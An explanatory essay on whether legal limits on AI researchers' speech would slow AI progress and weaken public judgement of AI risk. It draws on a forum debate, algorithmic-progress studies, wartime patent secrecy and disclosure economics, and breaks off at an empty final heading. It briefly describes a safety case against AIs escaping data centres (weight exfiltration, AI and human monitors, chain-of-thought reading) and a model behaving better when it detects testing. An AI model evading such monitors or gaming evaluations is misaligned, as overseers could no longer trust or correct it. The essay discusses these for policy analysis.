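# Would restricting what AI researchers may say damage public judgement of AI risk?

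## The proposal to restrict AI researchers' speech and the objection to it

Some people who want AI development to slow down propose limits on what AI researchers may publish, teach or tell one another. AI systems grow more capable partly because researchers find better methods and share them, so restricting that exchange would slow progress. The main objection is that the same researchers hold much of the evidence about how dangerous the systems are. A rule against discussing methods may also keep them from discussing dangers, which would leave the public, outside scientists and governments with less evidence for judging the risk. The same argument has arisen in other fields, including nuclear physics and cryptography. AI companies already limit by contract what their researchers may tell outsiders, but this proposal would use criminal law.

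A short version of the dispute took place in July 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum where people argue about AI risk. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, had just announced *AI 2040: Plan A*, a long scenario in which the United States and China slow AI down together and nearly all AI research happens in the open. One commenter complained that the group had left out "the most potent brake" on progress, which was to penalize researchers for passing new knowledge to one another. The commenter wanted governments to confine advanced knowledge of AI to researchers with a security clearance, who would sign a document acknowledging that spreading it is a serious crime. Chinese officials and researchers would always be present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones, because the commenter thought that keeping secrets from China would only lead it to invest more. As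 evidence that such rules can last, the commenter cited the limits the United States has kept since the Second World War on publishing about military radar, and the stricter ones on nuclear weapons. The commenter expected the restrictions to slow research drastically and considered this most of their benefit.

Someone writing as one of the plan's authors replied that such restrictions would have some benefits but would probably "hurt public epistemics" when it came to assessing AI risks and safety cases. The author added that restricting speech is generally bad "for the usual reasons", but was open to the stricter plan if the political will for it appeared and somebody could work out how to reduce the harms.

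In this debate, "public epistemics" means how well a society's shared beliefs follow the evidence and how well the society corrects its errors. The commenter says that twenty years ago, most people who dismissed the danger of AI did so because they doubted that AI could become as powerful as it is now. With good public epistemics, those people would have reconsidered the danger once such systems arrived, but the commenter thinks that they mostly did not.

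A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the writing to Plan A, describes one in *Introducing Plan A*. It concerns AIs at the level of the ablest humans, and its central claim is that they could not escape their data centres even if they wanted to. Several narrower claims hold that one up:

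- The connections out of the building are so slow that copying out the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, would take decades.
- Guards search people for USB drives as they come and go.
- AIs from other companies and countries watch everything the models do and refer anything suspicious to human monitors.
- The monitors can also read each model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that it writes out before it answers.
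- Researchers build some misaligned models on purpose, under tight control, to find out whether models of that strength hack or manipulate people well enough to get out.

Each of these is a factual claim that someone could check, and the whole case can fail if one of them is false. For instance, if the models' written reasoning stopped reflecting what they were doing, the monitors could not rely on it.

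### Plan A and Plan S

Plan A describes how two governments might delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans, until 2040. It is a recommendation, not a forecast, and it estimates that superintelligence would arrive around 2030 if nobody acted. In Alexander's summary, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of the existing ones, and move them into data centres that each side's auditors may inspect. The two countries then together raise a limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of human genius and use AIs of that level to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend.

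The plan would affect speech through what the group calls total research transparency. Nearly all frontier AI research, including algorithms, code and documentation, would be public, while the model weights, much of the training data and a little other sensitive material would stay secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the six authors, told Axios (*First look*, 9 July 2026) that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outside groups could "check the AI company's homework".

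The same group offers a more drastic option, Plan S, alongside Plan A. Under Plan S, governments ban AI research that needs large amounts of computing power and enforce the ban through declarations and physical inspections. In the main scenario, this halt lasts about six months in 2029. The author who answered the commenter called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

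Neither plan forbids researchers to talk. Under Plan A, governments regulate which experiments companies may run and make them show the results. Under Plan S, governments stop the large experiments but do not ban papers or conversations. The group had considered only part of what the commenter was asking for. Its supplement on openness, *AI 2040 transparency plan*, compares four designs, ranging from full publication to a shutdown. One would seal researchers inside secure data centres so that no algorithms got out, but none would make it a crime for researchers everywhere to share ideas.

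The supplement gives the reasoning behind the objection in more detail than the forum reply. Suppose the two governments have their deal. Officials must then decide which capabilities are too dangerous, which algorithms to allow, and whether a given line of safety research is worth the extra capability it brings. If the research is secret, the only experts with up-to-date knowledge work for the companies that officials are trying to regulate, which gives those experts a large conflict of interest. Showing the research to rival companies and chosen academics helps, since a rival has a strong incentive to report a competitor's recklessness. But all the companies share an interest in avoiding industry-wide rules, and officials still have to choose the right academics. Publication removes the dependence on these experts because anyone can then write a risk analysis, officials can read analyses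 by groups that disagree, and courts can draw on the published work.

Openness would leak algorithms to covert projects, meaning hidden AI efforts that break the agreement, and these would pick up most of what the open laboratories found. The group accepts this because it fears poor regulation more than covert projects, a judgement that the commenter's proposal in effect rejects. An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sides with the group in *Total research transparency would be nice*. METR itself works on a more limited alternative, auditing by third parties. The employee thinks that such auditing can achieve a lot, but that anything short of full openness would make it harder to know whether powerful AI systems deserve trust.

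### What the objection assumes

The forum reply compresses an argument that is easier to judge with its steps written out.

1. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, go on building and releasing new ones.
2. People outside those companies have to judge whether the safety cases hold.
3. Outsiders judge well only if researchers may tell them what they know.
4. A ban on telling them therefore lets more bad safety cases through.

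The commenter disputed step 1, arguing that anyone who worries about assessing safety cases expects the laboratories to carry on. The commenter wanted the laboratories closed and a blanket ban on creating and deploying new models. Under such a ban, there would be no new safety cases to assess. The AI Futures Project agrees on that last point. Its supplement compares how well informed public debate about safety cases would be under each design, and the entry for a shutdown reads "no new safety cases needed".

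This answer holds at best under a full ban, but the commenter proposed the speech restriction as a stopgap, worth having "unless and until" a ban becomes feasible. During that time the laboratories would still be releasing models and producing safety cases, so the objection applies in exactly the period for which the commenter wants the restriction. The commenter half conceded this, writing that if the will for a ban never materialises, the case for protecting public epistemics "becomes more persuasive". Even under a ban, the public would still have questions of risk to judge. The commenter would let models already in wide use keep running on the grounds that they probably cannot cause a loss of human control, which is itself a claim about risk. Somebody would also have to decide whether to keep the ban and when to lift it.

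The commenter also argued that public scrutiny does little good. In the commenter's view, people who have considered the issue and still see no great danger have failed to learn from the information they already have, so more of it will not change their minds. The commenter called watching the laboratories and applying pressure when they do something alarming "not much of a plan". This view rests on an estimate that, if the major laboratories carry on roughly as they have, there is a 98% chance of extinction or of losing real control over the future. At that figure, it hardly matters whether outsiders catch an occasional bad safety case, because disaster is very likely either way. For someone who puts the risk much lower, the main task is to tell safe systems from unsafe ones. Much of the disagreement about speech is therefore about the size of the risk, and nobody in the exchange argued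 for an estimate in any detail.

Still, the commenter needs the public too, since their main reason to hope for good public epistemics is that the public "starts making loud calls to stop the research". Evidence of danger seems most likely to prompt such calls. The remark about closed minds does not undermine this, because it concerns people who have already thought the matter through, and most voters have not. A restriction that serves the commenter's aims should therefore still let researchers share evidence of danger.

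None of this removes the original reason for a restriction, which is that controls on data centres work only while dangerous AI needs data centres. The commenter quoted Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who thinks researchers will reach human-level AI by trying out ideas on toy models and publishing what they find. He expects that once such an approach is known, tens of thousands of actors around the world could build superintelligence from scratch. Alexander, writing in favour of Plan A, says that agreements relying on inspection become impossible once a dangerous AI can be trained on academic hardware. He thinks that completely stopping the drift towards that point could take measures that seem authoritarian, and he would prefer the deal to achieve its purpose before the problem becomes pressing. Another participant in the discussion argued against total research transparency because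 a government can publish secret research later but cannot recall an algorithm that everyone has read.

The commenter's scheme has a gap at the same point. If cleared researchers found an algorithm that runs on modest hardware, the American and Chinese governments would both have it, because they would have inspectors in each other's laboratories, and each could run it without the other's knowledge. When asked how the deal would survive this, the commenter did not claim that it would. The commenter put the probability of human extinction within three years at 95%, even if only the two governments had the algorithm. The restriction was meant to delay the discovery in the hope that somebody would think of a solution in the meantime.

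### Sorting the restrictions

"Restricting speech" covers very different rules, and the objection bears on some of them much more than on others. Three questions separate them.

The restriction could cover methods for building AI systems, evidence of the systems' dangers, or warnings, meaning researchers' opinions about those dangers. The commenter's proposal widened during the exchange. It began with "cutting-edge learning algorithms", which are methods. A few comments later it covered any "insight, breakthrough or discovery", and then "plain old technical information about AI", which on a natural reading includes a test result showing that a model deceives its users. The author's objection is weak against a restriction on methods alone but strong against the broader version. The exchange hardly touched on warnings, although they are the easiest to protect, because a researcher can say that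 a project frightens them without explaining how it works. Kokotajlo's list of smaller steps for governments, in the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, includes protection for whistleblowers.

A state can enforce a restriction on researchers' speech by threatening prison, and an employer can do so by threatening dismissal, a lawsuit or the loss of shares. Researchers can also choose to hold back, and *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) recounts how computer-security specialists have spent decades working out norms for when to do so. Whether silence is imposed or chosen matters for public judgement, because people who choose it remain free to say that they are holding back, to explain why, and to speak up if their silence turns out to do harm.

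A finding kept from the public may still reach cleared peers, or auditors with the power to act on it. The commenter would inform only cleared researchers and foreign inspectors. That might be enough to enforce a treaty, but it would not let an unaffiliated scientist find a mistake that the inspectors had missed.

Four real cases show how far apart the answers can lie.

| Restriction | What it covers | Who imposes it | Who may still hear |
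|---|---|---|---|
| The US National Security Agency's plan, around 1980, to review cryptography papers before publication | Methods | The state | The agency's reviewers, and the public if they raise no objection |
| Confidentiality terms in Google DeepMind's contracts | Unpublished work, whether methods or risk evidence | The employer | Colleagues |
| OpenAI's exit agreements until 2024, which barred former staff from criticising the company | Warnings | The employer | Nobody outside the company |
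| Nate Soares's 2023 advice to keep some safety research private | Methods that come out of safety research | The researcher | People whom the researcher trusts |

The last row shows why methods and risk evidence may be hard to separate. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants AI development halted, supports interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. But he encouraged people whose findings could significantly advance AI capabilities to keep them private. In a later book, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a ban on publishing AI research. *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire*, a critique of that ban, argues that safety and capability research overlap heavily, so it is unclear which safety papers the ban would cover. For example, an account of how a model represents its goals might help both an auditor trying to spot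 deception and an engineer trying to train a stronger model.

The answer depends partly on how much researchers' silence would delay AI development and how much understanding the public would lose. Byrnes's view suggests the delay would be long. But another participant in the discussion estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods rather than more computing power) depends on large-scale computing, and if that is right, stopping the papers would cause much less delay. The loss of understanding depends on what people can learn without the researchers' help. The AI Futures Project ranks direct use of the models as perhaps the most important form of transparency, and a gag on researchers would leave that in place. If someone can write a rule that holds back methods but lets out evidence of risk, the commenter could get much of the delay with a fraction of the harm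 the author feared. Otherwise, any delay would also reduce public understanding.

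## How much restricting communication would slow AI progress

In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural network design that nearly all large language models now use. Google could have kept it secret, but publication let OpenAI and later Anthropic build their products on it. The LessWrong commenter treated giving ideas away like this as the normal way AI advances. If the law had forbidden Google's researchers to share the transformer, other companies would have had to discover it themselves or do without it.

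Byrnes (2025) takes this reasoning further in *Foom & Doom 1*. He believes that large language models will never become superintelligent, however much computing power they get. He expects a different kind of learning algorithm to get there, and he takes the human cortex as proof that one exists, since people invented farming, science and rockets with a single brain design. He guesses that training such a system to human level would take about one gaming graphics card. He does not defend this figure in the essay, and it rests largely on his own opinions about what the brain computes. He thinks progress depends on toy models, which are small experimental systems with no practical use. The researchers who build them post their papers on arXiv and their code on GitHub, two free public websites.

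If Byrnes is right, a ban on publishing would address the bottleneck, while limits on data centres would not. The ban would have to come early, because he thinks that once the new approach does anything impressive, superintelligence might take only thirty more person-years of work or less, which one small group could do without talking to anybody. He has no hope of such a ban. He calls regulating this kind of research "a hell of an ask" and finds it hard to imagine governments treating toy-model papers like nuclear secrets. He also acknowledges the AI Futures Project's concern that if the discoverers keep quiet, the public cannot evaluate the risks and few people can work on making the new systems safe.

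In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless somebody decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, MIRI feared that open publication could speed progress towards a superintelligence that nobody controlled. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, welcomed the step partly because it would generate data about its consequences. But it could not generate much data about how far secrecy delays progress, because MIRI was small, the rest of the field went on publishing, and outsiders cannot tell which of the unpublished results would have helped them.

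### Where the gains come from

The estimate on LessWrong that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing probably comes from MIT research. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* summarises that research and reports that under 10% of the gains do not depend on scale.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined why language models need so much less computing power to reach a given performance than they did in 2012. An earlier estimate had put the reduction at 22,000-fold by 2023. The team trained small transformers and swapped out later refinements, such as better optimisers and normalisation, to measure each one's effect. Most reduced the computing power needed by less than twofold, and all of them together by less than tenfold. The team also compared transformers of various sizes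 with LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with the computing power used, from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, the team puts the advantage at 352-fold. A better rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training text adds another 3.7-fold.

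Because these gains multiply, the team compares their logarithms. It can reconstruct a total gain of 3,360-fold. On that logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total and the two changes together account for 88%, so the 90% estimate is a fair report of the finding.

It is much weaker evidence that communication matters little. A method is scale-dependent if its advantage grows with computing power, which doesn't affect how easily one researcher can explain it to another. The transformer can be described in a short paper, and the rule for dividing computing power in a sentence. Google researchers published the transformer, and DeepMind researchers published the rule. By this accounting, most of the measured progress reached other companies through publication, which the commenter wants to stop.

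Researchers can discover some scale-dependent improvements without a giant data centre. The eightfold advantage appeared in models small enough to train on a single graphics card. But Gundlach and colleagues warn that some methods may look unimpressive in small trials, or even make things worse, and only companies with large clusters would find those.

The 88% figure is uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a commercial model's. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an analysis by the AI research group Epoch AI, notes that the team extrapolated its results to roughly 100,000 times as much computing power as it tested. The experiments also left out improvements in training data and in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind recent reasoning models.

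Data may matter more than model design. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), though he saw signs that new architectures and optimisers were starting to contribute more. Patel and Han tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by training small models with combinations of published model recipes and public collections of training text from 2019 to 2025, then scoring them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text improved efficiency 12-fold over the period, and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold.

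The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. The oldest recipe Patel and Han used, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so the biggest jump in the MIT accounting happened before their comparison starts. After that jump, better recipes made small models only about 24% more efficient each year. Patel and Han think this understates the value of model research, because many innovations made larger training runs possible rather than making small ones more efficient. They also suspect that carefully filtering text helps large models less than small ones.

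A ban on communication would slow some of the progress that comes from better data. For example, one of the newer techniques is to train a classifier that predicts which web pages will improve a model, and a researcher can explain that to a rival in a short conversation. Other improvements require spending and can't be passed on just by talking. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. A competitor who hears about such an environment still has to build or buy one.

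The leading companies have also stopped sharing much of what they know. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) wrote that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online. Frontier developers now keep most of their training methods secret, and Google DeepMind embargoes some of its papers. Most of any delay caused by these companies not sharing research with each other has therefore already happened. A new law would mainly affect academics, companies that still publish, such as China's DeepSeek, and staff who take ideas to a new employer.

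AI systems do a growing share of the research inside these companies, and a rule against talking to outsiders does not slow them. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who observed that many past improvements in data look like things automated researchers could find by running experiments and keeping what works. A company with enough computing power could therefore replace some of what it no longer hears from others with its own automated research.

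### How soon rivals find the same ideas

Hiding an idea causes little delay if others are about to have it too, even when the idea would have spread entirely by publication. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a reason to expect quick rediscovery, which is that the advantage of a scale-dependent method becomes harder to overlook as computing power grows. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, a clumsy first attempt might beat an LSTM 100-fold (a good one would beat it 1,000-fold), and any researcher who tried it would notice. Forethought concludes that attempts to hold back algorithms will work less well than people expect while training runs keep growing.

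If governments cap training runs, restricting communication has less progress to slow. Forethought calculates from the MIT results that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 at the budgets companies had. At a fixed and very small budget, the gain would have been 155-fold, nearly all of it from the transformer. Efficiency would then have doubled about every thirteen months, rather than every seven.

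The commenter wants the restriction as a stopgap while the laboratories are still running, but on Forethought's reasoning, a stopgap works worst when companies are adding computing power every year. It might do more during a halt such as Plan S, but by then the large training runs have stopped, and the main remaining danger is an algorithm that needs very little computing power. Byrnes expects such an algorithm. There is little sign of one in the record of language models, but he considers that record irrelevant because he expects a different kind of AI with different curves. Someone who agrees with him has a strong reason to restrict publication even after governments have closed the big data centres, while for anyone else the restriction adds little to the closure.

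Recent history suggests that secrecy between companies delays competitors by only months. OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1, its first reasoning model, and DeepSeek seemed to catch up within months while using less computing power. DeepSeek had already shown that it could find its own ways to train models with less computing. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 model took 2.8 million hours of chip time, against 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Neither case shows how much DeepSeek worked out alone and how much it learned from other people's papers and models.

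Attempts to measure catching up run into the same difficulty. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that, among models from 2023 to 2025, the computing power needed to match a given capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year, compared with about threefold in earlier work. A reader of the LessWrong copy objected that a few models drove the result, chiefly Llama 3.1 and xAI's Grok 3, whose makers had used enormous computing power to compensate for weaker methods. The reader expected the figure to fall back towards the older estimates without them. Latecomers can certainly match a wasteful leader with less computing power, but these figures don't show how soon they would match a leader whose advantage was a well-kept secret.

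### An example with five laboratories

A simple calculation shows how the answer depends on these uncertainties. Suppose that five equal laboratories do all the research and that each produces a fifth of the new ideas. Call *t* the share of algorithmic gains that talk can transmit. The rest, 1 − *t*, comes from things each laboratory has to do for itself, such as building data sets and tuning its own machines, and silence does not affect it. Under open exchange, every laboratory benefits from all five sets of ideas. Under a complete ban, each keeps its own fifth and rediscovers a share *r* of the other four-fifths. Its speed, compared with open exchange, is then

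(1 − *t*) + *t*(1/5 + 4*r*/5).

If talk can transmit 30% of the gains and laboratories rediscover half of their rivals' ideas, the speed is 0.88, so the ban slows algorithmic progress by 12%. If talk can transmit 80% and laboratories rediscover only a fifth, the speed is about 0.49. These inputs are illustrative, because the studies above do not measure *r* and would support a wide range for *t*.

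| | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *t* = 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| *t* = 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.87 |

The formula simplifies to 1 − 0.8*t*(1 − *r*), so a ban slows progress much only when most gains spread through talk (high *t*) and rivals rarely rediscover them (low *r*). The MIT results suggest a high *t* for the past decade, because the biggest advances were ideas that anyone could write down. Forethought's argument suggests a high *r* for ideas of the same kind. With both values high, the speed is near the bottom right of the table, a loss of perhaps an eighth.

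The ban would slow algorithmic progress but leave growth in computing power untouched. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power behind notable models rose 4.1-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by Byrnes, collects three estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency, all around three- or fourfold a year. Multiplying the threefold figure by the growth in computing power gives about 12.3-fold a year under open exchange. The ban would cut that to 10.8-fold in the milder example and 7.0-fold in the more severe one, so ten years of progress would take about 10.6 or 12.9 years. Epoch AI prefers a much higher guess for efficiency, tenfold a year, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold, ten years of progress would take nearly fifteen in the more severe example.

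The model leaves out some things that would make a ban more effective. Ideas build on one another, so a laboratory that misses one may also miss later ones that depend on it. Gundlach and colleagues also describe long stretches of small refinements broken by rare changes of architecture, so a ban that did almost nothing in most years could matter a great deal in the year when somebody found the next transformer. In other ways the model may overstate the slowdown. It assumes perfect silence between laboratories, while the AI Futures Project expects some algorithms to leak even from sealed ones. The commenter's scheme would also exempt cleared researchers. If cleared researchers in all five laboratories could talk to one another, the model would predict no slowdown, and any delay would come from excluding everyone else.

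### Patent secrecy in the Second World War

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies how wartime secrecy of the kind the commenter cited affected invention. From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order an inventor to keep a patent application secret. Anyone who disobeyed could lose the patent and, from 1941, could also be fined $10,000 and imprisoned for two years. The office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, one for roughly every 25 patents filed, and lifted nearly all of them at once in November 1945.

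Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret patents with open ones would be misleading. Gross therefore used the filing dates, which affected how long inventors had to keep quiet. Someone who filed in 1940 might have had to wait five years, but someone who filed in 1945 had to wait only months. For each filing year, he compared secret patents with open ones from the same technical class and checked whether later patents cited them. He took a citation as a sign that somebody had built on the invention.

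Among inventors outside the government's wartime research programme, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. Patents that officials considered for secrecy but left open showed no such pattern, so secrecy seems to have caused the difference. The gap was clearest in inventions that followed three or four years later, then faded. Gross interprets this as a lost generation of follow-on work, in which people took up the ideas eventually, but late. That is encouraging for the commenter, who asks only for delay.

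Secrecy also kept ideas from spreading. Gross traced technical words that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents, and found that words from secret patents became markedly more common in books and other patents only from 1945, when the secrecy orders ended. The orders also made firms that received many of them less likely to keep patenting in the affected fields. This effect lasted until at least 1960 and fell mostly on small firms and firms without a government customer.

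Gross found no effect on citations for the government's research contractors. These contractors could ask permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers, which may explain the difference. They look much like the cleared researchers in the commenter's scheme. If the comparison holds, the restriction would slow outsiders but barely slow the best-connected laboratories.

It is doubtful how much of this applies to AI. A secrecy order withheld the patent and could keep the product off the market, so part of the effect came from lost profits. Gross found, for example, that Du Pont's chemical catalogues of 1944 and 1946 listed almost nothing named in the titles of secret patents. An AI company, however, can keep a method secret and still sell the use of its model. Wartime officials also singled out individual inventions, whereas the commenter would cover a whole field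 for as long as possible. The 15% figure describes the chance that anybody cited a patent at all, which is not a direct measure of how much slower radar or synthetic rubber advanced.

### Whether secrecy would reward racing

The calculations so far assume that companies would try equally hard with or without a ban. The AI Futures Project argues that secrecy would make them try harder. A company's advantage comes largely from methods its competitors don't have. When all research is public, a new method gives its inventor no lasting advantage, so companies have less reason to hurry to find one. A ban on sharing research would make every discovery a commercial asset again.

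The group's example is chain of thought. Many AI researchers agree that being able to read a model's reasoning helps with safety. But each company has a reason to look for models that reason more effectively in a form people cannot read, because a competitor might get there first. If all research were published, a company that succeeded would give up some safety for an advantage its rivals would immediately share. If only government auditors could see the work, the company would keep the advantage to itself, and would also have a motive to persuade the auditors that the technique is less dangerous than it sounds.

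Economists have long made a more general version of this argument, which Bostrom traces to Joseph Schumpeter. In this version, firms invest in new ideas partly because they expect to profit from them alone for a while. Bostrom does not think this settles whether openness speeds up research, because openness saves firms from duplicating one another's work, and they have other reasons to do research, such as being first to use a result. Talented young researchers also like to publish because it builds their reputations. A ban would take that reward away, which might make the field less attractive and slow it further.

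Bostrom also suggests that openness could make a race more dangerous, because competitors with the same methods stay close together and a leader that stops for a safety measure may lose its place. Secrecy could give a cautious leader a longer lead to use for safety work. But the leader would have to choose to use it that way, and Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, warns that a lead may give little extra time if everybody else is racing.

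Supporters of a restriction can reply that governments would combine it with other measures. The commenter would ideally also ban new AI laboratories and stop investment in AI research. Plan A already includes direct limits on how fast companies may improve their algorithms. A company that expects to be refused permission to use a powerful new method has much less to gain from finding it first.

Whether that is enough depends on what each competitor expects the others to do. In Carlsmith's example of two countries, the chance of extinction is 50% if yours builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing is the better choice if you expect the rival to rush, but if you expect it to hold back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction and can easily be the worse choice. A government with inspectors inside the other country's laboratories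 could be somewhat confident that the other side was holding back. Private companies under a secrecy rule would not see each other's work, so they would have to trust the inspectors to catch a competitor that broke the limits.

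## What the public can infer when researchers cannot speak

A finding about a dangerous model passes through several groups of people before it affects what the public believes. Suppose a researcher at a frontier developer discovers that a model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested, and the developer relies on such tests in its safety case. Colleagues check the result, and the researcher publishes a paper or warns people outside the company that the tests are less reliable than they look. Outside scientists try to repeat the work on other models and argue over what it means. Journalists report the argument, and officials decide whether to accept the safety case. Most voters hear only about these last two steps.

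Developers already control much of this route. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes how METR gathered material from AI companies for a public report on the risk of losing control of their models. Each question needed an obvious connection to that risk, so METR could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact anything. For months, only a few people at METR could see and discuss all of the material. When they could talk to more of their peers, those discussions raised considerations they had missed.

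A legal restriction would cut the route in different places, depending on what it covered. For the finding about tests, the effects might look like this:

| Stage | Methods restricted | Risk evidence restricted | Warnings restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Gives the result but not the training recipe | Does not appear | Gives the result but no opinion on how serious it is |
| Outside analysis | Scientists can repeat the test if it works without the recipe | Scientists can test only the models they can already use | Scientists can repeat the test |
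| Press | Journalists can report the result and question the researcher | Journalists can quote the researcher's worry, with nothing to support it | Journalists depend on outsiders and the company to explain the result |
| Policy | Officials see the result but may struggle to check it | Officials weigh a bare warning against the company's full safety case | Officials may overlook the result |

### How much silence tells the public

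People also draw conclusions from silence. If researchers are free to warn of a danger and none do, that is a reason to worry less. The reason is stronger the more likely researchers were to warn of a danger if they had seen one.

Suppose that someone outside the company puts the chance that a new system is seriously dangerous at 20%. If researchers can speak freely, they give a warning with probability 0.8 when the system is dangerous and 0.1 when it is not. The chance of silence is therefore 0.2 for a dangerous system and 0.9 for a safe one. By Bayes' rule, the chance of danger after silence is

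(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.04 / 0.76 ≈ 5%.

Now suppose a gag cuts the chance of a warning to 0.1 for a dangerous system and 0.02 for a safe one. A few people still break the rule, but silence is now normal in both cases, and the same calculation gives

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.98) = 0.18 / 0.964 ≈ 19%.

So researchers' silence under the restriction is almost worthless as evidence. The figures are invented, but they are easier to picture as a thousand systems, of which 200 are dangerous.

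| | Free speech | Gag |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, with a warning | 160 | 20 |
| Safe, with a warning | 80 | 16 |
| Dangerous, no warning | 40 | 180 |
| Safe, no warning | 720 | 784 |
| Chance of danger after a warning | 67% | 56% |
| Chance of danger after silence | 5% | 19% |

People make the worst mistakes when they assume that gagged researchers are free to speak. Of the 964 systems that nobody has warned about, they expect about 51 to be dangerous, based on the 5% risk that applies when researchers are free, but 180 are. They can make this mistake without being lied to, because they may not know that a gag exists, especially if it is in a private contract such as the exit agreements OpenAI used until 2024. Someone who thinks the researchers are equally likely to be gagged or free would put the risk at 13%, which is too high if they are free and too low if they are gagged.

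The criminal law the LessWrong commenter wanted would at least be public, so a careful reader could allow for it and avoid the mistake, but would still lack the information. Imagine a regulator who approves any system with less than a 10% chance of serious danger. Under free speech, the regulator approves the 760 systems without a warning, 40 of which turn out to be dangerous. Under the restriction, a regulator who forgets about it approves 964 systems, including 180 dangerous ones. A regulator who remembers it approves none, and so rejects every safe system too. Someone who wants AI development to stop may welcome that last outcome, but it would result from ignorance about the systems, and a regulator with a 25% threshold would approve all 964.

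A restriction on methods alone still allows warnings, so it might leave these probabilities close to their values under free speech. A restriction on risk evidence could make warnings less informative, because people may issue them more carelessly if nobody can check them. Suppose the false-alarm rate rose from 10% to 30% while researchers still warned about 80% of dangerous systems. A warning would then raise the estimated probability of danger from 20% to 40%, instead of to 67%.

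### When a company stays silent

The researchers in the example would speak up about bad news, so their silence is reassuring. Silence from a company should usually arouse suspicion instead, because a company would rather publicise good news.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, worked out how suspicious people should be when information is withheld. He modelled a salesman who knows more about a product than the buyer and earns more commission the more the buyer purchases. The salesman may withhold facts but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the law punishes false advertising. Milgrom proved that if the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the salesman will disclose everything relevant to the purchase. The buyer assumes the worst about anything missing, so the salesman gains nothing by withholding it.

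Suppose developers score their models on a safety test from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent), with every score equally common. If none of them published, the public would assume an average score of 3, so developers with a 4 or a 5 would publish. The remaining scores average 2, so developers with a 3 would gain by publishing too. That lowers the average among the silent developers to 1.5, and those with a 2 publish. Only developers with a 1 have nothing to gain by publishing, so the public can infer that any developer who stays silent scored a 1.

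This chain breaks if silence might have an innocent explanation. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom noted that the number of facts the salesman holds could instead vary without the buyer being able to check it, but did not pursue the idea. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, sought to explain why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, which would move the share price but would not change the firm's future earnings. In one of his explanations, investors do not know whether the manager has any information to disclose, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news.

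A speech restriction could create the same kind of cover. Suppose there are ten developers, two with each score from 1 to 5, and a rule silences one of each pair. The public knows that half are under the rule but cannot tell which. The five silenced developers average 3. Of the other five, those that scored 3, 4 or 5 publish, and those that scored 1 or 2 keep quiet. The seven silent developers average about 2.6, which is higher than the score of either developer that chose silence. Under free disclosure, the public would have known that the worst developer scored 1. Under the rule, the public would assume about 2.6 for every silent developer, whether it scored 1 or 5.

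If the government published a list of the developers it had silenced, the public could again assume the worst about the rest. But if a rule silenced all ten, the public would rate every developer a 3.

Milgrom's argument also depends on the buyer noticing what is missing and working out why. In a variation, the buyer can take in only a few facts, and the salesman picks the most favourable ones. The buyer is still not fooled, because he assumes that everything left out is no better than the weakest fact he has heard. Voters and officials may be less suspicious than this buyer.

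### How true results can mislead

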